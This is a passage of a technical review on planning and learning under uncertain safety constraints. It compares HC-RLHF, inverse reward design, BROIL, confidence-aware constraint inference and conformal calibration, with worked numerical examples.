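The experiments used three small language models. According to the learned cost model, HC-RLHF produced fewer harmful responses than Safe RLHF for both Llama3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. When both methods gave safe responses, the reward model scored the HC-RLHF response higher in 70 per cent of cases for Llama and 92 per cent for Qwen. The Llama models trained with each method were then compared on 100 new prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. HC-RLHF won by 55 to 30 on helpfulness and by 46 to 29 on harmlessness, with the rest tied. With only 100 prompts, the lead on harmlessness is of borderline statistical significance.

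To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran the method 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with δ = 0.10, and it never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, 30 runs without a failure would have only a 4 per cent chance of occurring, so the result fits the theorem. But every candidate passed the test, so the experiment does not show how well the test rejects unsafe ones. In single runs on Llama with stricter caps, both methods succeeded at 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF succeeded at −9 and −12.

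### Errors in the cost model

The guarantee in HC-RLHF applies to the output of the learned cost model, so the test cannot detect harm that the cost model misses. The BeaverTails scores of the dominance-trained models have the same limitation. More test prompts would measure the cost model's output more precisely but would still not reveal that harm. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the general point that meeting an internal cost limit does not prove that the model predicted the real cost correctly, or that the cost covered every relevant harm.

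The cap on cost in HC-RLHF is hard to interpret because the method learns costs only from comparisons between responses. These comparisons fix only differences in cost, so they do not determine whether a cost of 0 marks the border between harmless and harmful. Safe RLHF adds terms to its training loss that push the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out.

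A planner could account for this error by training several cost models and basing the margin on how much their estimates differ. Suppose five cost models give a language model average costs of −2, −1.5, −1, 0.5 and 1. The overall average is −0.6, which meets a cap of 0. The standard deviation across the cost models is about 1.2, so with k = 1 the upper estimate is about 0.6, which exceeds the cap. The five cost models would need a common zero point, which separate labels of "harmful" and "harmless" could provide.

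Ensembles of cost critics, such as the one in BCPPO, do not capture uncertainty about what is forbidden, because all the critics learn from the same observed costs. Their disagreement can only reflect uncertainty about what will happen. Methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models are closer to what is needed, but *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several and found that the best one varied from case to case. It did not test whether using them improves a trained policy. Confidence-aware constraint inference instead builds the desired confidence into the learned constraint.

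New labels can reduce the error in the cost estimate itself. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), people label a small number of behaviours that the policy produces during training, and the method updates the cost model with those labels. The labelled behaviours come from situations the policy reaches, which may be rare in the original data. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, the researchers took a simpler precaution and tested candidate cost models by hand with normal and adversarial prompts.

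The measured effect of putting more weight on cost can depend heavily on the evaluator. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged, generate several responses to each prompt, and pick the one with the highest value of r − λc, where r is the reward, c is the cost, and λ is the weight on cost. They prove that the expected cost of the ideal policy for each λ never rises as λ rises, so a binary search can find the λ that just meets the cap on cost. For Llama, this λ was 0.6. Separate learned reward and cost models rated the responses as highly harmful at λ = 0 and much better at λ = 0.6, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed between λ = 0, 0.6 and 2.

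Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. That is plausible, but the result also fits a cost model that responds to features other judges do not consider harmful. The paper suggests repeating the calibration on resampled prompts and using one of the higher resulting values as a precaution. This allows for an unrepresentative set of prompts, but it would not correct errors in the cost model, because every repetition would use the same one.

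### What k means

The main objection to this method is that k does not correspond to any fixed probability of violation. The delivery example shows how loosely they are related:

| Range of k | Choice | Probability of exceeding the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.125 | Short | 0.20 |
| 0.125 to 0.153 | Medium | 0.05 |
| 0.153 to 4.92 | Long | 0.01 |
| Above 4.92 | Wait | 0 |

If costs were Gaussian, a plan that just met the cap at k = 4.9 would have about a one in two million chance of exceeding it. Long meets the cap at k = 4.9 but has a one in a hundred chance of exceeding it. At the other end of the table, a change in k of less than 0.03 switches the robot from Short to Long.

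Under a Gaussian distribution, k corresponds exactly to z in the Gaussian chance constraint, and setting k to 1.75 makes the upper estimate equal to the CVaR of the worst 10 per cent. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) uses this CVaR formula in one of the methods it tests, for costs that vary between episodes. For the delivery robot, the formula gives 3.6 for Short, 5.2 for Medium and 0.37 for Long, compared with true CVaRs of 4, 6 and 0.2. The estimates are close enough to lead to the same choice here.

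Without the Gaussian assumption, Cantelli's inequality still limits the probability that the cost exceeds the upper estimate to 1 / (1 + k²), which is 50 per cent at k = 1. But the inequality requires the true mean and standard deviation of the posterior, and an ensemble may supply neither. A larger k does not help if all the ensemble's members give the same wrong estimate.

Supporters can reply that the method works where exact rules do not. It has trained language models with three billion parameters and agents that take camera images as input. BCPPO needs only five extra critics during training and none afterwards. This is a good argument against mixed-integer programs, but a weaker one against CVaR, since *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* trained a language model of the same size with CVaR weights. The upper estimate is simpler to add to existing code, and it needs only a mean and a spread,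 whereas CVaR needs enough samples to estimate the tail.

The held-out test in HC-RLHF suggests a way to use k without assigning it a probability. The designer can treat k as a training setting, try several values, and measure violations on fresh cases with a judge that had no part in training. If people reviewed 299 independently chosen responses and found no violation, the designer could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 per cent for similar prompts. This requires reviewers who can recognise a violation, even if they could not write down the rule.

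## Treating the unknown constraint as part of an uncertain reward

A designer can also drop the separate cap on cost and give forbidden acts a very low reward. If each unit of cost carries a penalty, every hypothesis about the constraint becomes a hypothesis about the reward. The planner then has a posterior over reward functions and looks for a policy that does well across that posterior. Researchers disagree about whether every constraint can be rewritten this way, but much of the work on planning under uncertainty about what people want takes this form.

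### A stated reward as evidence

A designer's reward function may leave out something the agent should avoid. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later comes across lava, to which her function gives an arbitrary value. If the robot takes the function literally, it may drive into the lava.

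Inverse reward design treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the setting they have in mind. Let the true reward be a weighted sum of features of the robot's path, with weights w. Let φ̃ be the average features of the path that the stated reward w̃ produces in the design setting. Then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β wᵀφ̃)

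where β is higher for a more skilful designer. Alice's maps had no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is 0 whatever reward she writes, and the true weight on lava has no effect on the likelihood. Every possible lava weight therefore keeps its prior probability. The robot learns how Alice values dirt and grass, and its posterior stays wide for lava, just as one walk round the left of an obstacle leaves the right edge unknown.

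The exact calculation would require solving a planning problem for every reward function Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it with less computation. The robot works out how it would behave on the design map under the stated reward, then applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if it had observed β demonstrations of that behaviour.

The method was tested on simulated grids. The design maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. In one version, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on another, and the robot went to the target that registered as a target on both. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector. It received only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. It still avoided lava more often than a robot that took the stated reward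 literally. Both robots did much worse when Alice defined her reward on the output of a terrain classifier, because the classifier could label a lava cell as a target before the planner evaluated it.

### Why the worst case needs a reference point

A posterior over rewards does not by itself make a robot cautious. Maximising expected reward over the posterior is the same as planning with the mean reward, for the same reason that the risk-neutral rule was easy to compute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sampled reward functions from the posterior and chose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the samples.

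This rule is sensitive to where the reward scale has its zero. The delivery example shows the problem if each unit of cost carries a penalty of 5:

| Option | Score under A (0.80) | Under B (0.15) | Under C (0.04) | Under D (0.01) | Mean | Average of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | 6 | −10 |
| Medium | 8 | 8 | −52 | −52 | 5 | −22 |
| Long | 5 | 5 | 5 | −5 | 4.9 | 4 |
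| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these scores, the worst-case rule selects Wait, since every other option is negative under some hypothesis. If we subtract Short's score from every option's score under each hypothesis, Short scores 0 throughout, every other option is negative under A, and the rule selects Short. If we use Medium or Long as the reference instead, the rule selects that option. The rule selects the reference option unless another option scores higher than it under every hypothesis, and no option here does. The option with the highest expected reward does not depend on the reference, because changing the reference shifts every option's mean by the same amount.

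The choice of reference therefore determines what the robot falls back on when it is unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three references. Using the robot's initial state encourages it to stay put, while using the average features from the design setting encourages it to do what it would have done there. The third reference was a measure of how much reward was available overall. The average features worked best in their grids, probably because the robot could usually still find a path like those on the design maps. They expected the best choice to depend on the situation.

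They also compared choosing the worst reward function once for the whole path with choosing it separately at each step. The second method can combine penalties that don't occur together in any single hypothesis, as in the example of the two rooms and one delicate floor. It still worked better, apparently because the robot had only a limited sample of reward functions. Suppose a map has four unfamiliar terrains, each equally likely to be good or bad, and the robot draws ten reward functions. The chance that at least one draw makes all four terrains bad is only 48 per cent, but the chance that every terrain is bad in at least one draw is over 99 per cent. Choosing the worst case at each step can therefore compensate for a small sample, though it also makes the robot more cautious.

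Both versions avoid anything unfamiliar, including good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. They suggest that the robot use its posterior to ask the designer questions, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines such questions with risk-averse planning.

### Maxmin apprenticeship learning

When demonstrations are available, the demonstrator's behaviour is a natural reference. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted average of known features, with unknown weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. Their rule is

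maximise over π the minimum over w of { wᵀμ(π) − wᵀμ(π_E) }

where μ(π) is the vector of total discounted features under policy π, and π_E is the demonstrator's policy. This is a zero-sum game in which the agent picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights. The agent can always copy the demonstrator and get 0, so the best policy is at least as good as the demonstrator's under every permitted reward.

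The agent can do much better than the demonstrator because the non-negative weights specify which features are good. In a driving simulation, one demonstrator drove slowly while trying to hit other cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions per second. The features rewarded speed, avoiding contact and staying on the road. From this demonstrator, the agent learned to drive at medium speed with no collisions, and it learned the same behaviour without any demonstrations. If the designer does not know which features are good, each must appear with both signs. No policy can then be guaranteed to beat the demonstrator, and the agent has to match the demonstrator on every feature. For much the same reason, CoCoRL tended to avoid driving at 30 km/h after demonstrations that averaged 40 and 50.

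Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, turned the game into one linear program. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on whichever feature is worst for the agent, so the program maximises a number B subject to

B ≤ Vᵢ(π) − Vᵢ(π_E) for every feature i

together with the usual flow equations, where Vᵢ is the total discounted value of feature i. On a grid of 256 by 256 cells, this took about 10 minutes, compared with 24 for the fastest version of the earlier algorithm.

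The linear program also showed a weakness of considering only the worst case. After learning from a driver who cared only about speed, its policy scored 8.84 on average over 10,000 random sets of weights, compared with 8.25 for the demonstrator and 9.83 for the slower algorithm, which has the same worst-case guarantee. Syed and colleagues suggest that several policies were better than the demonstrator's and that the linear program chose poorly among them. A pure worst-case objective gives no credit for doing better in the other cases.

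### Combining the average and the tail

Brown and colleagues object that the maxmin rule takes no account of how likely each reward function is, so the agent may guard against one that contradicts the demonstrations. Their method, Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning (BROIL), uses the posterior and maximises

λ E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)]

R is the uncertain reward function, ψ measures how well policy π does under R, and CVaR is the average of ψ over the worst tail, which now contains the lowest values instead of the highest costs. The weight λ ranges from 0, where only the tail counts, to 1, where only the mean counts.

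With N reward functions sampled from the posterior, each with probability pᵢ, this becomes a linear program much like the one for the CVaR constraint:

maximise λ Σᵢ pᵢ ψᵢ + (1 − λ) ( η − Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ / (1 − α) )

subject to zᵢ ≥ η − ψᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

plus the flow equations. Here ψᵢ is the policy's performance under reward function i, η is again the tail threshold, and zᵢ measures how far ψᵢ falls below it. For a grid with 3,600 states, the program took about two minutes on a laptop. Tail risk appears in the objective here, whereas the CVaR constraint puts it under a cap, so the program always has a solution. But a large enough gain on average can outweigh a bad tail.

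In the first test, a factory chooses whether to replace a machine's parts or do nothing at each of four stages of ageing. Doing nothing has a low expected cost, but that cost is uncertain, and its upper tail grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior, without any demonstrations, and set α to 0.99. The best policy never replaces parts when λ = 1, but when λ = 0 it sometimes replaces them in the second and third stages and always does in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ gave much better tails for a small loss in expected return. Only 20 of the 2,000 samples fall in the tail, so the exact replacement probabilities could change with a fresh draw.

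### Return or regret

Brown and colleagues let ψ be either the policy's expected return or what they call baseline regret, which is that return minus the demonstrator's under the same reward function.

They compared the policies based on return and regret on a grid of red and white cells with an exit in one corner. The single demonstration stayed on white cells all the way to the exit. It suggested that red was worse than white but not how much worse, and it did not cover the part of the grid where a shortcut to the exit crosses red. With 2,000 posterior samples, α = 0.95 and λ = 0, the policy based on return took a shortcut through a red cell. The policy based on regret avoided red completely and began to take shortcuts only at higher values of λ.

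A simplified version explains the difference. Suppose the detour crosses six white cells, and the short cut crosses two white cells and one red. Under one hypothesis, each white cell has a penalty of 1 and each red cell a penalty of 8; under another, the penalties are 4 and 5. The demonstrator crossed six white cells.

| Route | Return if white costs 1, red 8 | Return if white costs 4, red 5 | Lowest return | Lowest return relative to demonstrator |
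|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way round | −6 | −24 | −24 | 0 |
| Short cut | −10 | −13 | −13 | −4 |

For an agent that evaluates plans by return, the bad case is that all floors carry a high penalty, and the short cut helps because it crosses fewer cells. An agent that evaluates plans by regret ignores this case, since the demonstrator would have incurred the same high penalties. Its bad case is that red is far worse than white, because then it would do worse than the demonstrator.

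Regret is the more natural choice when the agent is inferring a prohibition. The demonstrator's avoidance of red may be the only sign that red is forbidden, and measuring regret keeps the agent away from red until the expected gain is large enough. The drawback is that regret does not penalize the agent for repeating a risk the demonstrator took. If the demonstrator crossed a dangerous cell out of ignorance, an agent that also crosses it incurs zero regret.

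BROIL beat both the maxmin linear program and a risk-neutral method on this grid, in both expected return and tail performance. This is weak evidence about real performance, because the comparison scored the policies against the same posterior that BROIL had optimised against. The behaviour of the other two methods is more informative. Both tried to match the demonstrator's average features, which made their movements so random that they did not always reach the exit quickly.

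### The delivery robot

With a penalty of 5 per unit of cost and a 10 per cent tail, the delivery robot's combined scores are 16λ − 10 for Short, 27λ − 22 for Medium, 4 + 0.9λ for Long and 0 for Wait. The robot chooses Short if λ is above about 0.93 and Long if it is below. It never chooses Medium, which scores lower than Short on both the mean and the tail.

Even a small weight on the tail is thus enough to change the plan, but the result also depends on the penalty:

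| Weight on the mean (λ) | Short | Long | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalty below 6.4 | 6.4 to 250 | Above 250 |
| 0.5 | Below 2.2 | 2.2 to 45 | Above 45 |
| 0 | Below 1.3 | 1.3 to 25 | Above 25 |

Demonstrations may provide little information about the penalty. If a person who knew that C was true took Long for a reward of 5 instead of Short for a reward of 10, then avoiding 4 units of cost was worth at least 5 to them, so the penalty is at least 1.25 per unit. Their choice would not set an upper limit, and depending on how far the penalty is above 1.25, the robot should take Short, Long or Wait. A planner that fixes the penalty at 5 therefore removes part of its uncertainty by assumption. It could instead include several penalties among its hypotheses, but the largest would then dominate the tail.

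Whether the robot measures return or regret can also change its plan. With a penalty of 30 and λ = 0, Long's return has a tail average of −1 and the robot waits. If the robot instead measured regret against users who had always taken Long, Long would score 0 under every hypothesis. Waiting would score −5 under A, B and C, so the robot would take Long.

### Larger systems

For systems with continuous states or unknown dynamics, where the linear program does not apply, Javed, Brown and colleagues optimise the BROIL objective by gradient steps in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021). In each round, the agent tries its current policy and scores the same runs under every sampled reward function. It finds which functions make up the worst tail and then takes an ordinary policy-gradient step, in which reward function i has the weight

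pᵢ ( λ + (1 − λ) / (1 − α) ) inside the tail, and pᵢ λ outside it

With λ = 0.5 and a 10 per cent tail, a reward function in the tail counts eleven times as much as an equally probable one outside it. The extra scoring takes computation but no additional experience.

In one test, a simulated robot could reach its goal faster by crossing grey ground whose reward was uncertain. The reward for being on the grey ground was 5 on average, but with probability 0.05 it was −500. At high λ the robot drove straight across, at λ = 0.45 it partly avoided the grey ground, and at low λ it took a long way round. The policy for λ = 0 was worse than the one for λ = 0.2 in both mean and tail. Training became unstable near λ = 0, probably because reward functions enter and leave the tail abruptly.

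Other tests used a posterior inferred from a few rankings of demonstrations. In the first, a robot had to collect rubbish while staying out of a grey border, and the three ranked pairs it learned from left its goal unclear. In the second, a robot arm learned from five pairs, none of which showed the arm in a region that sometimes lay between it and its target.

| Measure | Single best estimate of reward | Mean of posterior | Mean and tail combined |
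|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of rubbish collected | 2.6 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Steps in the grey border | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Arm: steps in the unknown region | 28.4 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Arm: steps at the target | 16.8 | 94.5 | 102.0 |

The last two columns come from the same posterior, so the planning rule accounts for the difference between them. The arm's mean reward function gave the unknown region a positive value by accident, and only the third method treated that value as uncertain. Caution also improved performance in the rubbish task. The mean reward function valued being on white ground about as much as collecting rubbish, so the robot had little incentive to collect any. Many other reward functions in the posterior gave white ground a negative value, so a robot that also had to do well under those could not simply stay on it.

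In a third test, on the Atari game Boxing, the combined objective averaged 23.9 points and no other method averaged more than 2. These results somewhat overstate how well the method would do in practice, because the paper reports them at the best value of λ for the rubbish task (0.8) and for Boxing (0.3). A designer who did not know the true reward could not choose λ that way. The arm results vary widely and come from only three training runs, so the small difference in steps at the target is weak evidence of a real difference.

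The other obstacle to larger systems is getting the posterior, since older samplers solve a new planning problem for every candidate reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) avoids this by training a neural network to learn a probability distribution over Q-values, the total reward an agent can expect from each action if it acts optimally afterwards. A short calculation then gives the rewards without any planning. The method learned to play two Atari games from raw images about as well as a leading method that gives only a single estimate.

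A small grid example shows how an agent can use the resulting uncertainty. The agent knows the reward of every tile except one, which lies on the direct route to the goal. One demonstration is consistent with both crossing that tile and going round it. Under the mean reward, the direct route is worth 8.0 and the way round 5.2, so the agent crosses the tile. If the planner subtracts two standard deviations from each reward, the direct route drops to 2.7 and the agent goes round. A little more than one standard deviation would have been enough. Subtracting a margin from each reward corresponds to adding one to the cost at every step.

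Bajgar and colleagues also optimised CVaR directly on 100 random grids, with five short demonstrations in each. They compared their posterior with one from a slow, nearly exact sampler. Under the true reward, random behaviour scores 0 and the best possible behaviour scores 100. The last two columns show each policy's score under the sampler's posterior, where scores can exceed 100.

| Posterior used for planning | Objective | Return under true reward | Mean return over posterior | Average of worst 10% |
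|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sampler | Mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Slow sampler | CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Q-based method | Mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| Q-based method | CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |

With the Q-based posterior, planning for the tail lowered mean return by 16.8 points and raised tail return by 0.7, a gain well within the margin of error. Yet the method's 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward in 90 per cent of states. Accurate uncertainty estimates for individual states are evidently not enough, because a policy's tail return also depends on how errors in different states combine. Tail planning with this method therefore remains unproven, even on 64-cell grids, and the Atari tests did not include it.

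### Copying a demonstrator's attitude to risk

Another group of methods also combines demonstrations with CVaR, but aims to make the agent as cautious as the person it learns from. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extends earlier work by Majumdar and colleagues on inferring a person's attitude to risk from their choices. It models the person as minimising a coherent risk measure, a family that includes average cost, CVaR and worst-case cost. Ten people played a driving game in which they had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it. From about a minute of driving per person, the method reproduced styles from nearly risk-neutral to very cautious, and it predicted their driving better than a model that assumed everyone minimises average cost.

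Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, instead train an agent to

minimise E[C(π)] subject to CVaR[C(π)] ≤ CVaR[C(π_E)]

where C(π) is the total cost of a single run. The agent does not know the demonstrator's cost function, so it trains against the one under which it compares worst with the demonstrator. The tail here consists of unlucky runs. BROIL's tail consists of reward functions under which the policy does badly on average.

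The distinction matters because demonstrators usually know the constraint. A person who walks close to the edge of a familiar obstacle may be taking no risk, but a robot that copied this relaxed attitude to risk without knowing where the obstacle ends would be reckless. In the rubbish-collecting test, an imitation method that estimates CVaR over runs collected only 1.1 pieces on average, the fewest of the six methods. Javed and colleagues attribute this to the method considering only the risk from chance under a single reward function.

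A demonstrator's attitude to risk still matters for inferring the constraint. Someone who fears slipping will keep well away from an obstacle, and a robot that assumes they are risk-neutral may conclude that the obstacle is larger than it is. Telling caution apart from a larger obstacle takes varied evidence. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) examines how much demonstrations in a single environment leave unknown about a person's attitude to risk, and how to design further environments that narrow it down.

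## How much performance is lost for each reduction in violations

Each planning rule has a risk level, the number that sets how cautious it is. If a designer solves the same problem at many risk levels and plots each plan's reward against its probability of violation, the best plans form a frontier. Along the frontier, the agent can reduce violations only by giving up reward. The delivery robot's frontier has four points:

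| Option | Reward | Probability of exceeding the cap | Reward lost per percentage point of risk removed, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0.20 | – |
| Medium | 8 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Long | 5 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The first step removes 15 percentage points of risk for 2 units of reward. The last removes one point for 5 units, nearly 40 times as much reward per point. Brown and colleagues found a tradeoff similar to the first step in their machine-replacement test, where putting some weight on the tail improved it greatly for a small loss in expected return.

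Which plans lie on the frontier depends on how the designer measures violations. If the measure is average cost in the worst 10 per cent of the posterior, Medium does worse than Short and also earns less, so it is no longer on the frontier.

### The same number under two rules

The same risk level gives different degrees of caution under the chance constraint and CVaR, as the earlier table of thresholds showed. The robot earns 10 with δ set to 0.20 but only 5 with a CVaR tail fraction of 0.20, and the tail fraction would have to be at least 0.60 to get Medium. Comparing rules by the plans they produce is therefore more informative than comparing them by their settings.

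The robot's choice also changes abruptly at the thresholds. Raising δ from 0.049 to 0.05 increases the reward from 5 to 8, but raising it further has no effect until 0.20. At δ = 0.05, a small error in the posterior can matter just as much, because the robot would have to give up Medium if the probability of C were 0.041 instead of 0.04. A designer who doubts the posterior should choose a δ well away from any threshold.

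Randomising between routes would smooth out the jumps under CVaR. The best mixture of routes earns about 5.8 with a tail of 0.05, 6.2 with a tail of 0.20 and 7.4 with a tail of 0.40, whereas a robot that must pick one route earns 5 at all three. Systems with more options have smaller jumps, but a robot that can pass an obstacle only on the left or the right will still switch abruptly.

### Building a confidence level into the learned constraint

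Many methods that learn a distribution over constraints pass only its mean to the planner, so the plan cannot account for how much evidence supports that mean. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer choose a confidence level, then aims to learn a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

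Let φ(τ) be the fraction of people who would judge a path τ to be safe. The method represents uncertainty about this fraction with a Beta distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. A neural network compares τ with every demonstration and outputs the distribution's two parameters, α₁ and α₂. α₁ − 1 acts as a count of the evidence that the path is permitted, and α₂ − 1 as a count of the evidence that it is forbidden.

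The method then replaces the mean with φ*(τ), the largest number that satisfies

P( φ(τ) ≥ φ*(τ) ) ≥ λ

where λ is here the confidence level. This makes φ*(τ) the 1 − λ quantile of the Beta distribution. Suppose that every comparison counts fully in the path's favour, so that four comparisons give α₁ = 5 and α₂ = 1:

| Favourable comparisons | Mean | φ* at 30% confidence | φ* at 50% | φ* at 70% | φ* at 90% |
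|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

A higher confidence setting makes the path look less safe, but more evidence reduces this effect. At 30 and 50 per cent confidence, φ* is above the mean, so in this example those settings are less cautious than a method that uses the mean.

Training alternates between the policy and the constraint. With the constraint fixed, a primal-dual method trains the policy to earn a high reward on paths that φ* rates as safe. Training then adjusts the network to make the demonstrations more probable under a model in which each path's likelihood is proportional to e^(βr(τ)) φ*(τ). Here r(τ) is the path's reward, and β sets how strongly reward influences the demonstrator. Training then recalculates φ* and repeats the cycle.

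Because φ* is part of the likelihood, each confidence level needs its own training run and produces its own Beta distributions. The objective does not force the spread of these distributions to match the real uncertainty about the constraint.

### What happened as confidence rose

The main sweep used Blocked Walker, a simulated two-legged robot that must not walk too far backwards. Both the violation rate and the reward fell as Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues raised the confidence level from 30 to 50, 70 and 90 per cent, with 150 demonstrations at each setting. The paper plots the results as curves, and its text gives bounds instead of exact rates. It reports that the method met its target at all four levels, which at 90 per cent confidence means violations in at most a tenth of runs.

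At 70 per cent confidence, the violation rate fell below 30 per cent in four of five simulated robot tasks. The exception was Biased Pendulum, in which a cart balances a pole and earns more reward further to the left, but must not go beyond position −0.015. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues note that all the methods they compared struggle with this task, though theirs had the fewest violations.

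Random noise may explain much of the failure. The highest reward in Biased Pendulum starts at −0.01, only 0.005 short of the limit, and the paper describes noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 at every step. If that noise acts directly on the cart's position, a cart at −0.01 would cross the limit almost half the time even if the agent knew the exact limit. Raising confidence in the constraint would then help only by keeping the cart much further from the limit.

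Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues found that 70 to 80 per cent confidence gave the best balance overall between reward and violations. The violations in their training curves happened in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues point out that such uncertainty-aware methods still need online data, so a physical robot trained this way could break the constraint many times while learning it.

### Whether stated confidence predicts the violation rate

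The confidence level is a probability over hypotheses about the constraint, whereas the violation rate is a frequency over runs. The two can differ greatly because a mistake about the constraint affects every run, as with repeated deliveries in one building.

Suppose a method learns constraints for many tasks at 80 per cent confidence, and this confidence is accurate. When the learned constraint is strict enough, slips still cause violations in 5 per cent of runs. When it is too loose, violations occur in 60 per cent. The average violation rate is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 16 per cent. If slips cause violations in 30 per cent of runs rather than 5, the average rises to 36 per cent, even though the confidence is just as accurate.

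The sweep in Blocked Walker does not test the confidence level directly. All its runs had the same true limit, and a violation rate below 10 per cent could come from an accurate constraint or from a policy that rarely approached the limit. A direct test would involve learning the constraint from many separate sets of demonstrations and counting how often the learned constraint was strict enough.

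The method also sets its quantile for each path separately. Even if each path's value were correct with probability 0.9, the probability that all the values are correct would be lower. A policy optimized for high reward will tend to take the paths that the constraint wrongly permits.

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues checked calibration on 500 simulated paths, half of them feasible. In four of the five robot tasks, their feasibility estimates were more accurate than those of an earlier method that uses the mean constraint. In the fifth, Biased Pendulum, accuracy was similar. However, the check used a fixed mix of paths rather than those a policy would choose, and did not test whether 70 per cent confidence was right 70 per cent of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that the policy will obey the true constraint.

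The measured violation rate also depends on the constraint the evaluator assumes. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) measures how often robot manipulation exceeds a force limit. With a single limit of 50 newtons, the overall violation rate was 45 per cent, and even 92 per cent of expert demonstrations of handling butter exceeded the limit. When each task's limit was set 10 newtons above the 99th percentile of the experts' peak forces, with a minimum of 50 newtons, the overall rate fell to 8.6 per cent.

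### Setting the margin from observed errors

Conformal prediction links the risk level to a frequency by measuring errors on held-out cases. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, apply it to industrial planning problems with a learned constraint. One model predicts an outcome, such as a reactor's product flow, and a second predicts the size of the first model's error. The planner must keep the whole interval

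prediction ± q × predicted error

within the permitted range. The multiplier q plays the same role as k in an inflated cost estimate, but the method sets it from data. For a 90 per cent target, q is approximately the value that 90 per cent of the held-out cases do not exceed when their actual errors are divided by their predicted errors.

The conformal method was compared with an earlier method that trains up to 50 models on resampled data and requires 90 per cent of them to predict that the plan is feasible, which is a chance constraint with the ensemble used in place of the posterior. On 100 reactor problems, the ensemble came close to 90 per cent true feasibility with neural networks but not with the three other kinds of model, while the conformal method reached the target with all four. In the neural-network comparison, the conformal method's plans had objective values about 7 per cent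 worse on average than those of the other methods. In a second problem, designing food baskets that people would find acceptable, only the conformal method reached the target, and the difference in cost was around 1 per cent.

The guarantee assumes that the optimiser does not favour plans for which the interval is wrong. This is a demanding assumption, since Ovalle and colleagues themselves warn that optimisers exploit small errors in learned constraints, but they found that it held approximately in their experiments. In robotics, *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) acknowledges the related problem that a deployed controller may reach different states from the controller that collected the calibration data, which would invalidate the stated confidence.

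*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the threshold during operation. In the long run, the task controller's actions violate the learned safety condition on at most about the chosen share of steps. The condition uses a learned safety score, so real violations can still go undetected when that score is wrong.

Calibration requires examples of the true outcome, which demonstrations of safe behaviour do not provide. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), people provide these examples by stopping a run when it becomes unsafe, which is easier than taking over the controls or writing down a rule.

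A safety filter can meet its overall target for missed hazards and still miss many hazards of one kind. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, trained classifiers to predict whether an action would make a ball hit a wall or a block in a simulated maze. They used conformal calibration to let through at most 2 per cent of hazardous actions. One classifier let through 1.8 per cent overall but 15.3 per cent of the hazards caused by the block. It relied on a compressed version of the camera image that had lost the block, and the overall rate stayed low because it did well on walls.

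### How better information moves the frontier

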